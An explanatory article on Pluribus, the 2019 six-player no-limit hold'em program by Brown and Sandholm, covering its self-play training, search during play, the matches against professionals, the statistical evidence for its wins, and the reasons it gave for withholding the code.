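# Pluribus: the 2019 six-player poker program and the decision to withhold its code

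## Six-player poker and the strategy Pluribus computed in advance

Pluribus is a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University in collaboration with Facebook AI. Sandholm was a professor of computer science at the university, and Brown was finishing his doctorate there while working as a research scientist at Facebook. Brown and Sandholm (2019), published in *Science* that July, reported that Pluribus had beaten elite professionals. Earlier programs had outplayed the best humans at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker. These are all two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses, and much of the theory behind the programs holds only for such games.

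Before any match, Pluribus computed a coarse strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint strategy, for the whole game. During a hand, it improved on the blueprint through depth-limited search, which looks ahead only part of the way to the end of the hand.

### The rules

Each player starts a hand with two private cards. Five shared cards then go face up on the table in stages: three together, then a fourth, then a fifth. There are four rounds of betting, one before the first shared cards and one after each stage. A player whose turn it is can fold (give up the hand and any money already in the pot), call (match the largest contribution so far) or raise (put in more than anyone else has). If all but one player fold, that player wins the pot. Otherwise, the pot goes to the remaining player with the best five-card hand made from their two private cards and the five shared cards.

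Two forced bets open each hand, so there is always money to play for. In the Pluribus matches these were a small blind of $50 and a big blind of $100, and the players took turns paying them. Every player began each hand with $10,000, or 100 big blinds, regardless of earlier results. The supplement to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) explains that this reset let them count each hand as a separate sample. "No-limit" means a player may raise by any whole-dollar amount from the legal minimum up to all their remaining chips.

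Because the private cards are hidden, the value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would bet the same way. If a player bets big only with the best hands, opponents will soon start folding to those bets. A poker strategy therefore has to assign probabilities to the possible actions in every situation, such as raising with a particular hand 30% of the time and calling with it 70%.

### Nash equilibrium with two players and with more

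All the earlier superhuman game programs tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also protects the person who plays it. Suppose Ann and Bob both play their parts in an equilibrium, and Bob switches to another strategy. By definition, Bob cannot do better on average than before. Since Ann wins exactly what Bob loses, she cannot do worse on average, whatever strategy he chooses. If the two take turns in each seat, she will at least break even on average, and in a game as complicated as poker she will usually win, because opponents make mistakes that cost them money.

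The argument fails with a third player. Bob's switch may now cost both Bob and Ann money, which Carol collects. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, attribute the loss of the two-player guarantees to the fact that one player's gain no longer equals another's loss. The definition of an equilibrium also doesn't cover two players changing strategy together. In a small example from MacQueen and Wright (2023), *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, one player can relax or defend, while two others can attack that player or each other. It is an equilibrium for the first to relax while the other two attack each other, because an attacker who switches targets alone is left open to his rival and doesn't gain. If both switch at once, they both attack the relaxed player, who loses despite still playing an equilibrium strategy.

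Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game. Several players each choose a spot on a ring at the same time, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the stands are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly, and the players can't tell which one the others have in mind.

*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, a 2012 paper, describes a contest in which three players each choose one of twelve places around an island for a stand. Customers are spread evenly along the shore, and the players share 24 points each day. Even spacing is an equilibrium and gives each player 8. Suppose the places are numbered like a clock face, and the first player chooses 12 as part of the arrangement 12, 4, 8, the second chooses 1 as part of 1, 5, 9, and the third chooses 2 as part of 2, 6, 10. Each has followed an equilibrium,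 but because they followed different ones, the three stands are side by side. The middle one gets 2 points and its neighbours get 11 each. Two players can also cooperate against the third. If the third picks places at random, the pair can expect 9 points each, leaving 6 for the third.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players can follow different equilibria without harm, because any equilibrium strategy for one forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that in other games, players who follow different equilibria can end up arbitrarily badly off, even if each equilibrium is good for everyone.

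No known algorithm efficiently finds an equilibrium in games with three or more players, and exact methods become impractical even for very small games. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tests on three-player Kuhn poker, a toy game with one card per player and a single round of betting. One exact method solves the game in 1.1 seconds with a four-card deck, but with five cards it had found no solution after eight hours.

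Equilibrium play can still do well in practice. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that agents playing equilibrium strategies did well in a three-player game despite having no worst-case guarantee. But in multiplayer games there is no reason to expect this in advance.

### From Libratus to a different goal

Brown and Sandholm had already built Libratus, which in January 2017 beat four specialists at two-player no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands. Their paper *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports a winning margin of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus computed a detailed strategy for the first half of the hand in advance, then worked out a finer one during play, always calculating through to the end of the hand. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* reports that the advance computation took millions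 of core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour) and terabytes of memory, and the calculation during play grows exponentially with the number of players. According to Facebook AI (2019), the older techniques would not have scaled to six-player poker even with 10,000 times the computing power.

For Pluribus, the two researchers stopped aiming for an equilibrium. They said they wanted a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals, whatever its strategy might be in game-theoretic terms. This is a sensible response to the Lemonade Stand problem, but it changes what can count as evidence. In a two-player game, at least a smaller one, researchers can measure how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium, whereas the claim for Pluribus rests on its results against particular opponents.

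### Shrinking the game

The version of two-player no-limit hold'em that Libratus played has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, and adding players increases that number. No computer can consider each one separately, so Pluribus learned on an abstraction, a smaller game that allows only some bet sizes and treats similar hands as the same.

The abstract game drastically reduces the number of bet sizes. At any decision point it offers fold, call and between one and 14 sizes of raise, scaled to the pot. The choice is widest in the first betting round, where Pluribus usually plays straight from the blueprint. In the third and fourth rounds the first player to raise has at most three sizes (half the pot, the whole pot or all remaining chips), and anyone who raises after that has at most two. Even so, the abstract game contains 664,845,654 sequences of actions. Self-play reached only 413,507,309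 of them. Brown and Sandholm set aside memory for a sequence only when it first came up, which cut the memory they needed by more than half.

The blueprint also groups similar hands together. Before any shared cards appear, there are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, but many differ only in suit. A two and a six of spades, for example, is worth the same as a two and a six of hearts. Counting equivalent pairs once leaves 169, and the blueprint treats each one separately. There are about 1.3 million distinct situations in the second round, 55 million in the third and 2.4 billion in the fourth. For each of these rounds, a clustering algorithm sorted the situations into 200 buckets, and the blueprint plays every hand in a bucket the same way. An average bucket holds 6,434 situations in the second round and about 12 million in the fourth.

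A ten-high straight may thus share a bucket with a nine-high straight. This is usually harmless, but the difference occasionally decides a large pot. Libratus made much finer distinctions, with no grouping of cards in the first two rounds and more than a million buckets in each of the last two. Pluribus could use coarser groups because it does not rely on the blueprint alone after the first round.

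Brown and Sandholm used no human games as data, but they did rely on human judgement. They chose the raise sizes by hand, after seeing which sizes earlier versions of the program tended to use, and they sorted the cards into buckets using features specific to poker.

### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned to play the abstract game through self-play, against copies of itself. The algorithm is a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). For each action at each decision point, it keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much better or worse that action would have done than the strategy in use. It then shifts towards the actions with the most regret. At the start, every total is zero and all six copies play at random.

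Pluribus used Monte Carlo CFR, which samples possible hands because going through all of them on every iteration would take far too long. On each iteration, the algorithm picks one player, called the traverser, and updates only that player's regrets. It deals random cards, and when one of the other five players has to act, it draws a single action according to that player's current probabilities. At each of the traverser's decisions, the algorithm tries every available action and follows each to the end of the hand. It can do this because it has the strategies of all six players and can calculate how each would have responded. The next iteration uses another player as the traverser.

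Suppose the traverser has $100 in the pot and currently folds, calls and raises with equal probability. With these cards and these replies, folding loses the $100, calling ends in a win of $400 and raising in a win of $600. The average over the three is $300. The algorithm adds to each action's regret the difference between its own result and that average: −400 for folding, +100 for calling, +300 for raising. In symbols, with v(a) for the result of action a and v for the average under the current strategy,

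R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v.

One hand says little, since the cards may have been lucky, but over a great many hands the luck tends to even out. The totals then become probabilities by a simple rule. The algorithm ignores every action whose regret is negative and divides the probability among the rest in proportion to their regret:

probability of a = max(R(a), 0) / sum of max(R(b), 0) over all actions b.

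If the regret totals are +30 for calling, +10 for raising and −20 for folding, the positive regrets add up to 40, so the player will call 75% of the time (30/40), raise 25% of the time and never fold. The traverser still tries folding on later iterations, though, and the total for folding can climb back above zero as the other players improve. If no action has positive regret, all get equal probability.

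Early in self-play, Pluribus experimented with limping, which means entering a hand by calling the big blind rather than raising. As training went on, it gradually stopped limping except as the small blind, who has already put in half the amount needed to call. Good human players had long believed that only the small blind should limp.

### Forgetting the early hands and skipping the bad ones

Regrets accumulate, so the totals still include the first iterations, when everyone was playing at random. Ordinary CFR gives each iteration the same weight, so the first still counts for 1% after 100 iterations. Pluribus used a variant called Linear CFR, which gives the first iteration weight 1, the second weight 2 and so on. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the first iteration's share after T iterations as 2/(T² + T), which is about 0.02% for T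 = 100.

In practice Brown and Sandholm applied the weights in blocks. Every ten minutes they multiplied all the regrets so far by a fraction, first 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. After n such steps, the regrets from the first ten minutes have been multiplied by 1/(n + 1) in total and those from the second ten minutes by 2/(n + 1), so the weights still increase linearly. They stopped this discounting after 400 minutes, when the multiplications had begun to take more time than they saved. In tests on parts of two-player hold'em, this weighting made learning about three times as fast.

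The algorithm also saved time by skipping very bad actions. After the first 200 minutes, 95% of iterations skipped actions whose regret had fallen below a very low threshold, except actions in the last betting round and those that end the hand at once. The other 5% explored every action, so that one dropped too soon could recover. Brown and Sandholm suspect that their version of this technique roughly doubled the speed.

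Skipping also makes the crude card buckets work better. All the situations in a bucket share one strategy, which is a compromise between what would suit each of them best. Good players fold most hands early in six-player poker, so many of those situations rarely come up in sensible play. If the algorithm visits them only a twentieth as often, they affect the shared strategy less, and it can better fit the hands that players actually hold.

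### What self-play promises at a table of six

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies that CFR passes through converges to a Nash equilibrium. No theorem guarantees this with six players. Brown and Sandholm still used averaging, though they acknowledge that they had no theoretical reason to prefer the average to the latest strategy. For the first betting round, the blueprint is an average taken after the first 800 minutes of training. For the later rounds, it combines snapshots saved every 200 minutes from then on.

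Some weaker guarantees still hold. In any finite game, a player who uses CFR does as well on average, in the long run, as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) adds that CFR eliminates strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and then any actions that become dominated once those are removed. This prevents plain blunders, but the guarantees fall well short of explaining why the program should beat professionals.

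Both guarantees cover only play among the copies that trained together. Those copies can develop habits that suit one another but that a new opponent may not share. MacQueen and Wright suggest why poker may avoid this problem. If a multiplayer game were a sum of separate two-player zero-sum games, and each player's strategy held up in every one of them, then strategies learned through self-play would also hold up against new opponents. They conjecture that good players, human or machine, stay within a part of Texas hold'em that comes close to having this structure.

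They could not check hold'em itself because it is too large. On three-player Leduc poker, a game with eight cards and two rounds of betting, they ran self-play from many different starting points and found that the game was close to such a sum in the region the learned strategies occupied. A small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-play strategies do badly with unfamiliar partners, was much further from such a sum. The contrast is encouraging, but full hold'em is far larger than three-player Leduc, so the result may not hold there. Facebook AI made a related point when it announced Pluribus, saying that poker gives players little chance to communicate or collude, and that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

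In November 2026 Li and Huang proved the first conditional safety guarantee for refining a blueprint during play among three or more independent players. They tested it on three-player Leduc poker and on Kuhn poker with up to six players.

### The cost

Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. It needed less than 512 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processors. Brown and Sandholm estimated that this would cost about $144 at the cloud-computing rates of the time. A larger computation would have given a finer blueprint and better play, but they wanted a blueprint that would fit, when compressed, on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory during a match.

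The university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), compared this with around 15 million core hours for Libratus, roughly 1,200 times as much. That somewhat overstates the difference. Brown and Sandholm's short 2017 paper, *Libratus*, gives a total of about 25 million core hours for the older program, of which 13 million went on experiments and evaluation and only 6 million on the strategy computed before the match. Pluribus's 12,400 core hours should be compared with those 6 million, which makes the ratio a little under 500. The $144 covers only one run of the finished method and excludes the earlier versions of the program that Brown and Sandholm learned from.

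## Search during play and the matches against professionals

From the second betting round on, Pluribus always searches for a finer strategy than the blueprint. In the first round, it searches only if no more than four players remain in the hand and someone's raise differs by more than $100 from every size in the blueprint. It rounds any other raise that isn't in the blueprint to a nearby size that is.

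### Looking ahead when cards are hidden

A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. This works because a chess position is worth the same however the players reached it. In poker, the value of a situation also depends on the earlier betting, which reveals something about the players' cards.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which Ann chooses first and hides her choice until Bob has chosen. Suppose Ann's program looks one move ahead and assumes that Bob will play his equilibrium strategy of choosing at random. Each choice then wins, loses and draws equally often, so all three are worth zero, and the program may settle on always playing rock. Bob could exploit this by always playing paper, and Ann would lose every game.

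Earlier poker programs avoided this problem with methods that require too much computation for six players. DeepStack, a two-player program from the University of Alberta, used values that depended on what the players believed about each other's cards, which meant solving huge numbers of smaller games in advance. Libratus searched to the end of the hand, so it had no stopping point to evaluate.

### Four ways to play on

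Pluribus stops its search early, and at that point each player still in the hand picks one of four strategies, called continuation strategies, for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call and raise more often, respectively. To make the folding version, Brown and Sandholm multiply the probability of folding by 5 at every decision, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 100%. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, the new values are 50, 60 and 30, which add up to 140. Dividing each by 140 gives about 36% for folding, 43% for calling and 21% for raising.

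The players choose at the same time and may mix the four. They must make the same choice in all situations they can't tell apart, so an opponent can't fold more often only when Pluribus holds strong cards. The search treats the choice as one more action in the game and learns it through regret, like any other. In the rock-paper-scissors example, Bob could now choose "always paper" at the stopping point, and the search would show that always playing rock loses. In poker, opponents can punish a player who bluffs too much by calling more often.

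In Pluribus, every player has this choice. In the two researchers' earlier two-player version, only the opponent had it, and the searching player had to follow the blueprint. This gave the opponent too much power and made the program play too defensively.

A search in the first round stops at the end of that round. A search in the second round, if three or more players reached it, stops at the start of the third round or right after the second raise, whichever comes first. In all other cases, the search runs to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm estimate in their supplement that depth-limited search probably cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000, and they call it the most important improvement behind six-player play.

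### Planning for every possible hand

Since opponents will fold to a player who bets only with strong hands, Pluribus tracks each player's range, which is the probability of each private hand the player could hold, given the play so far. At the start, every two-card hand is equally likely. After each betting round, Pluribus updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. If a strategy raises 90% of the time with a pair of aces and 10% of the time with a pair of fives, a raise multiplies the odds of aces relative to fives by nine.

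Pluribus tracks how likely it is to hold each possible hand from the viewpoint of an outside observer who can't see its cards. Before acting, it works out how to play every hand it could hold, balancing its play across them so that its bets don't give its cards away. It then plays the hand it actually holds according to that strategy.

During a search, Pluribus distinguishes every hand in the current round and sorts the hands in each later round into 500 buckets. It considers one to six raise sizes. If an opponent bets $150 when its model includes only $100 and $200, Pluribus adds $150 to the model and searches again from the start of the betting round.

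The opponents' ranges are harder to estimate because their strategies are unknown. Pluribus calculates what it would have done in their place and assumes they did the same. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe search. It has no guarantee against exploitation, even in two-player zero-sum games, and sometimes produces highly exploitable strategies. Safer methods exist for two-player games, but they tend to do worse in actual play. Unsafe search is also about four times as fast, because it can ignore hands that a player would already have folded. Pluribus reduces the risk by searching from the start of the betting round, which allows for changes opponents may have made to their strategies earlier in the round.

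Pluribus also never adapts to its opponents, so a player who found a weakness could keep using it. Brown and Sandholm note that human players had learned to beat programs that played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after gaining experience against them. The matches therefore tested whether Pluribus had such a weakness.

Pluribus ran on two processors with less than 128 gigabytes of memory. Libratus had used 100 processors, and AlphaGo, the Go program that played Lee Sedol in 2016, had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors. A single search took between 1 and 33 seconds. Pluribus played a hand against copies of itself in about 20 seconds, roughly twice as fast as professionals play.

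### Two kinds of match

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against five professionals at a time, and also tested five copies of the program against one professional. Each professional had won at least $1 million playing poker.

Thirteen professionals took part in the five-human matches. They included Greg Merson, who won the main event of the World Series of Poker in 2012, and Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at six-player no-limit cash games. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days, with five players chosen each day from those available. Each human kept the same alias throughout, so the others could learn a player's habits without knowing who it was. The researchers did not disguise Pluribus or set a time limit. They asked the players to play four tables at once and not to collude or use software.

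The players shared $50,000 according to their results. The Brown and Sandholm supplement gives the pay per hand as $(1 + 0.005X), where X is the player's win rate in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/game), adjusted for luck. A rate of 10 mbb/game equals one big blind per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm capped X at 120 in either direction, so pay ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 a hand. Within those limits, winning one more big blind was worth $5. The professionals had a reason to play well, but the stakes were modest for people with their earnings, and they couldn't lose their own money.

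In the one-human matches, Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, the 2000 World Series main event champion, each played 5,000 hands from home against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. The copies couldn't deliberately collude against the human, because Pluribus had no way to identify its opponents.

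### Removing luck from the results

Poker results are so noisy that good professionals often lose money over 10,000 hands. To reduce the noise, Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool). Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) proved that AIVAT doesn't bias the average result.

AIVAT starts from the money a player actually won or lost and corrects for random events whose probabilities are known. These include the deal of the cards and Pluribus's own random choices. Suppose Pluribus bets half the time in some situation and checks (declines to bet) the other half. A rough estimate puts the bet at $300 and the check at $100, so the average is $200. If Pluribus happens to bet, AIVAT subtracts $100 from its final result, and if it happens to check, AIVAT adds $100:

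adjusted result = actual result − estimate for the action taken + average estimate over all actions.

The corrections cancel out in the long run, even if the estimates are wrong. With an estimate of $900 instead of $300, AIVAT would subtract or add $400, and these corrections would also cancel out. Poor estimates leave more noise in the result but don't bias it towards either side, as long as nobody chooses them to fit the outcome.

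AIVAT also averages what Pluribus would have won with each hand it could have held in the same situation, which is possible because Pluribus plans its play for all of those hands. AIVAT can't correct for the humans' choices, because nobody knows how likely they were to choose each action. In the one-human matches, Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with a copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted the copy's result.

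AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of about 9, so without it the researchers would have needed about nine times as many hands for the same precision. The method had already helped in DeepStack's matches against 33 professionals. Burch and colleagues report that DeepStack won 492 mbb/game before adjustment, with a 95% margin of error of 220, and 486 mbb/game after adjustment, with a margin of 40.

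### The results

Pluribus won in both formats after adjustment. The standard error in the table shows how far luck typically moves the average. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if Pluribus were only a break-even player.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five professionals, one copy of Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
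| Elias and Ferguson, each against five copies | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | about 0.31 |

Loeliger's one-human match finished too late for the *Science* paper, so his result comes from Facebook AI's announcement. The p-value in the table was calculated from the announcement's figures. He lost half a big blind per 100 hands, which is well within what luck could explain, so the match shows neither that Pluribus was better than him nor that the two were equal.

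Facebook's announcement also gives a p-value of 0.021 for the five-human matches, while the paper gives 0.028. The difference probably comes from 13 hands that the professionals played beyond the planned 10,000. The paper leaves these hands out, although counting them would raise the win rate to 50.9 mbb/game and, with the same standard error, lower the p-value to about 0.021.

### The chips Pluribus lost

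Before adjustment, Pluribus lost money in the five-human matches. Paterson and Sanders (2025) note this in *Playing the Player*, a white paper about their own poker program, and call the results "contentious". From the published hands, Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, calculate an unadjusted result of −70 mbb/game, with a standard error of 88. At these stakes, that is a loss of about $70,000 over 10,000 hands. The record of the hands appears sound. According to *Validation*, in the documentation for the PHH poker-hand file format, the format's developers checked their version of the hands against the payoffs in the original data.

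Press reports missed the distinction. TechSpot wrote that Pluribus had won "a virtual $48,000", which is the adjusted figure converted into dollars.

The loss is still weak evidence that Pluribus was the worse player. With a standard error of 88, the 95% interval runs from about −240 to +100 mbb/game, which includes breaking even and the adjusted result of +48. Paterson and Sanders say that 10,000 hands are too few for a reliable conclusion. Their program's results varied by as much as 180 mbb/game between stretches of that length.

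Their account of AIVAT, however, is wrong. They describe it as a scorecard that compares each decision with a theoretically perfect strategy, so that a correct bluff scores well even when it loses money. AIVAT uses Pluribus's own probabilities, not a perfect strategy, and only to work out how lucky its random choices and cards were. If an opponent calls a bluff, AIVAT calculates how Pluribus's whole range would have done against that call and gives no credit for the bluff being correct. A program that played badly would have a negative adjusted result in the long run.

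A better reason for caution is that outsiders can't reproduce the +48 mbb/game. AIVAT needs the probability of each action Pluribus could have taken, and the published hands show only the action it took. When Kim and Sandholm applied an older method that corrects only for the cards, they got −98 mbb/game with a standard error of 85, hardly more precise than the raw chip results. The evidence that Pluribus won the five-human matches therefore depends on a calculation that only people with access to the program can repeat.

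Kim and Sandholm also show how such a calculation could go wrong. After seeing the published hands, they used an optimisation method to choose value estimates that made the results look as consistent as possible. All 14 players, Pluribus included, then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other estimates, they could "prove" that any given player had won or lost. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased holds only if researchers fix the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm know of no study that broke this rule, and they say the Pluribus results were correct. This is not an independent check, since Sandholm co-wrote both papers.

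### How much the statistics can bear

The p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus wins. A two-tailed test, which covers losses as well as wins, doubles it to 0.056, just above the usual 5% threshold. One-tailed testing is defensible here because the question was whether Pluribus could make a profit, but a result whose significance depends on the choice of test is not decisive by itself.

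The one-human matches strengthen the case, with a two-tailed p-value of 0.028, below the usual 0.05 threshold. A standard method for combining tests gives about a four-in-a-thousand chance of combined results this far from zero if Pluribus could only break even in both formats. Adding Loeliger lowers the average win in the one-human matches to 23 mbb/game, but the extra hands reduce the standard error to about 10, so the evidence of a profit against the three as a group stays about as strong. All these figures treat hands as independent, which is only approximately true when people adjust their play.

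### Six players at the table, often two in the hand

In Texas hold'em, most players fold in the first betting round, so a large share of hands become two-player contests. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues argue in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) that this leaves it unclear how programs like Pluribus would do in games where everyone stays involved throughout. They built a program for Liar's Poker, a bidding game in which all players take part until the end. Their three-player evidence is thin, because in 100 hands against elite players the program's lead was too small to distinguish from luck.

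Pluribus still won at six-player poker, and the first round is a real six-player problem, because a player must decide which hands to play with several opponents still to act. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *No limit* that going from two players to six was "actually a big deal". But the objection limits what the victory shows about other multiplayer games. It also fits MacQueen and Wright's conjecture that good hold'em play comes close to a sum of two-player games, where self-play is better justified.

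### The word "superhuman"

Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that he would "certainly characterize that as a superhuman performance". Facebook AI defines "superhuman" as beating human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. The claim is reasonable by that definition, though the evidence is less decisive than the announcement suggested.

The data don't establish the stronger claim that Pluribus is better than every human. A player can profit at a table of six by winning from the weaker opponents while breaking even with the best one. The individual results of the thirteen professionals are too noisy to rule this out, and Loeliger's near-even match leaves the question open. In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) credit Pluribus with surpassing human experts but note that one top professional finished roughly even, and in their abstract they say only that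 programs are "competing with" the best humans in six-player games.

### What the professionals noticed

Pluribus learned poker without data from human games, so professionals could compare its habits with their own. The clearest difference was in donk betting, which means ending one betting round with a call and then opening the next with a bet. Poker players traditionally regard this as a mistake, but Pluribus did it far more often than professionals do.

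Its bet sizes also surprised them. Michael Gagliano, one of the thirteen, said in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement that Pluribus made several plays that humans don't make at all, especially in how much it bet. Ferguson told Facebook AI that Pluribus's hands were hard to work out and that it was very good at getting paid for its strong ones. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random. He said professionals try to do the same, but most people can't do it consistently.

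## The decision to withhold the code, and online poker since

Brown and Sandholm described Pluribus in detail but did not publish the program. They said releasing it could harm online poker, where people play for money against opponents they can't see. Two firms in which they held stakes also had exclusive rights to most of the code.

### What they published

*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) contains pseudocode, an outline of a program written for human readers. The self-play part is close to complete and includes constants such as the regret (−300,000,000) below which most iterations skip an action. A good programmer could turn that part into working code.

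The pseudocode for search is much less detailed, although Pluribus's developers call search "the most intricate component of the system". It shows that Pluribus searches at the start of each new betting round and whenever an opponent makes a bet that isn't in its model. But the search itself appears as a single command, so readers have to work out what it does from several pages of prose.

Those pages describe some problems that are easy to miss. Suppose Pluribus has bet, an opponent replies with an unexpected raise, and Pluribus searches again from the start of the betting round. If checking was as good as betting, the new search may produce a strategy that always checks with this hand. Because that strategy never bets, the search can leave play after a bet unoptimized, and Pluribus's next move could be nonsense. Brown and Sandholm solve this by fixing the probabilities of the actions Pluribus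 has already taken, but only for the hand it actually holds.

The two researchers leave out some of Pluribus's settings. They list the raise sizes for the last two betting rounds but not for the first two. They say that Pluribus uses one search algorithm when the rest of the hand is "relatively large" and another when it is small, but don't give the cut-off.

The hands from the five-human matches are public, but Brown and Sandholm kept back the source code and the finished blueprint.

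### The reasons they gave

In *Science*, Brown and Sandholm wrote that people play poker commercially, so "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits". They offered the pseudocode to help anyone who wanted to reproduce the work. They did not explain how they weighed the risk.

Brown told Business Insider that the researchers had withheld the code "in part because of the potential impact on the poker community". He also warned MIT Technology Review that the program "could be very dangerous for the poker community", as New Atlas' *Landmark AI system beats poker pros in multi-player Texas hold 'em* (2019) reports.

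He also answered questions on the forum Hacker News, and gwern collected some of the replies in a Reddit thread, *Pluribus*. Brown didn't think the poker world would be happy about a release. He added that hardly anyone still played two-player limit hold'em professionally, whereas six-player no-limit was very popular. The comparison is fair, because a University of Alberta program had effectively solved the two-player limit game in 2015, and a strong program does less damage in a game that few people play for money.

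### The firms that licensed the code

In the *Science* paper, both authors also declared competing interests. They had ownership interests in two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which had exclusively licensed earlier game-solving code from Sandholm's laboratory. This code made up "the bulk of the code in Pluribus".

According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Sandholm had founded both firms. Strategy Robot worked on defence and intelligence, and Strategic Machine worked on poker, gaming, business and medicine. The university and Facebook had written additional poker-specific code for Pluribus. The parties agreed not to use this code for defence, but they could otherwise use it as they wished.

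Brown and Sandholm therefore had a financial reason to keep most of the program private, whatever they thought about online poker. A public release would have given Strategic Machine's competitors code for which it held an exclusive licence. The licence may also have prevented the researchers from publishing that code, though neither the paper nor the university's announcement mentions such a restriction. Brown's phrase "in part" is consistent with a financial or legal reason, but he did not name one in the remarks Business Insider quoted.

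None of this shows that the concern about poker was a pretext. Both motives lead to the same decision, so it is impossible to tell from the decision which mattered more. The authors also disclosed their interests in the same paper, so readers could compare them with the stated reason.

A later decision gives some evidence that the concern was real. In 2020, Brown and three colleagues at Facebook introduced ReBeL, a program for two-player zero-sum games that combines search with neural networks trained through self-play. They released its code for Liar's Dice, a bidding game with hidden dice, but not for poker, citing the risk of cheating as part of the reason. ReBeL could quickly adapt to different bet sizes and amounts of money on the table, which would make it more useful to a cheat than a program built for fixed amounts.

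Sandholm was not an author of the ReBeL paper, so his laboratory's licences are a less likely explanation there. The choice also shows that a partial release was possible. Other researchers could run and study the method without receiving a poker player. (The company, by then renamed Meta, released the code for Cicero in 2022.)

### The case for withholding

In Bloomberg's 2024 podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots*, the reporter Kit Chellel put online poker sites' revenue at about $3 billion a year and the bets at probably $100 billion or more. Players see only a username and a small picture, so they don't know who or what they are playing.

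Facebook AI calculated that Pluribus would have won about $1,000 an hour in the five-human matches if each chip had been worth a dollar. Most people play for far lower stakes. With a big blind of $1 instead of $100, the same win rate would earn about $10 an hour, before the site's fees. But a program can play day and night, and weaker opponents would probably lose faster than elite professionals did.

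Pluribus also needed little hardware, so anyone with a copy could have used it. Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse.

Building a copy from the paper is harder, and checking that it works may be harder still. Brown said on Hacker News that training was very cheap, but luck made it slow to compare versions. In a press report that gwern quotes, Elias recalled that an earlier version had holes in its play, such as bluffing too often. Brown and Sandholm changed and retrained the program after Elias and other players made suggestions. Someone working from the pseudocode wouldn't have had that help, whereas a release would have supplied a program that professionals had already tested.

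Withholding the code was also reversible, because Brown and Sandholm could publish it later, but they could not take it back once others had copied it.

### The case for release

The method was public, and a run of self-play cost about $144. Brown wrote that it was "now quite inexpensive to make a superhuman poker bot". A skilled group with money to gain could therefore try to build one. Withholding the code would only slow such a group down, though it would stop people who could run a finished program but not write one.

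At least one programmer, Agnar22, has tried to recreate the program from the paper, posting an unofficial implementation called *Pluribus* on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project's plan runs from two-player Kuhn poker up to no-limit hold'em. The plan shows that the paper's description was detailed enough for outsiders to start, though not that the result plays well.

Withholding the code also made the research harder to check. Outsiders can't recalculate the adjusted win of 48 mbb/game, and they can't test a new six-player program against Pluribus, which would be the most direct way to measure progress.

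Brown and Sandholm could have reduced the first problem without releasing a working player. For each decision in the 10,000 hands, they could have published the probabilities Pluribus assigned to its actions with every hand it might have held, along with AIVAT's value estimates. Other researchers could have repeated the calculation, and the data would have exposed Pluribus's strategy only in situations that had already come up.

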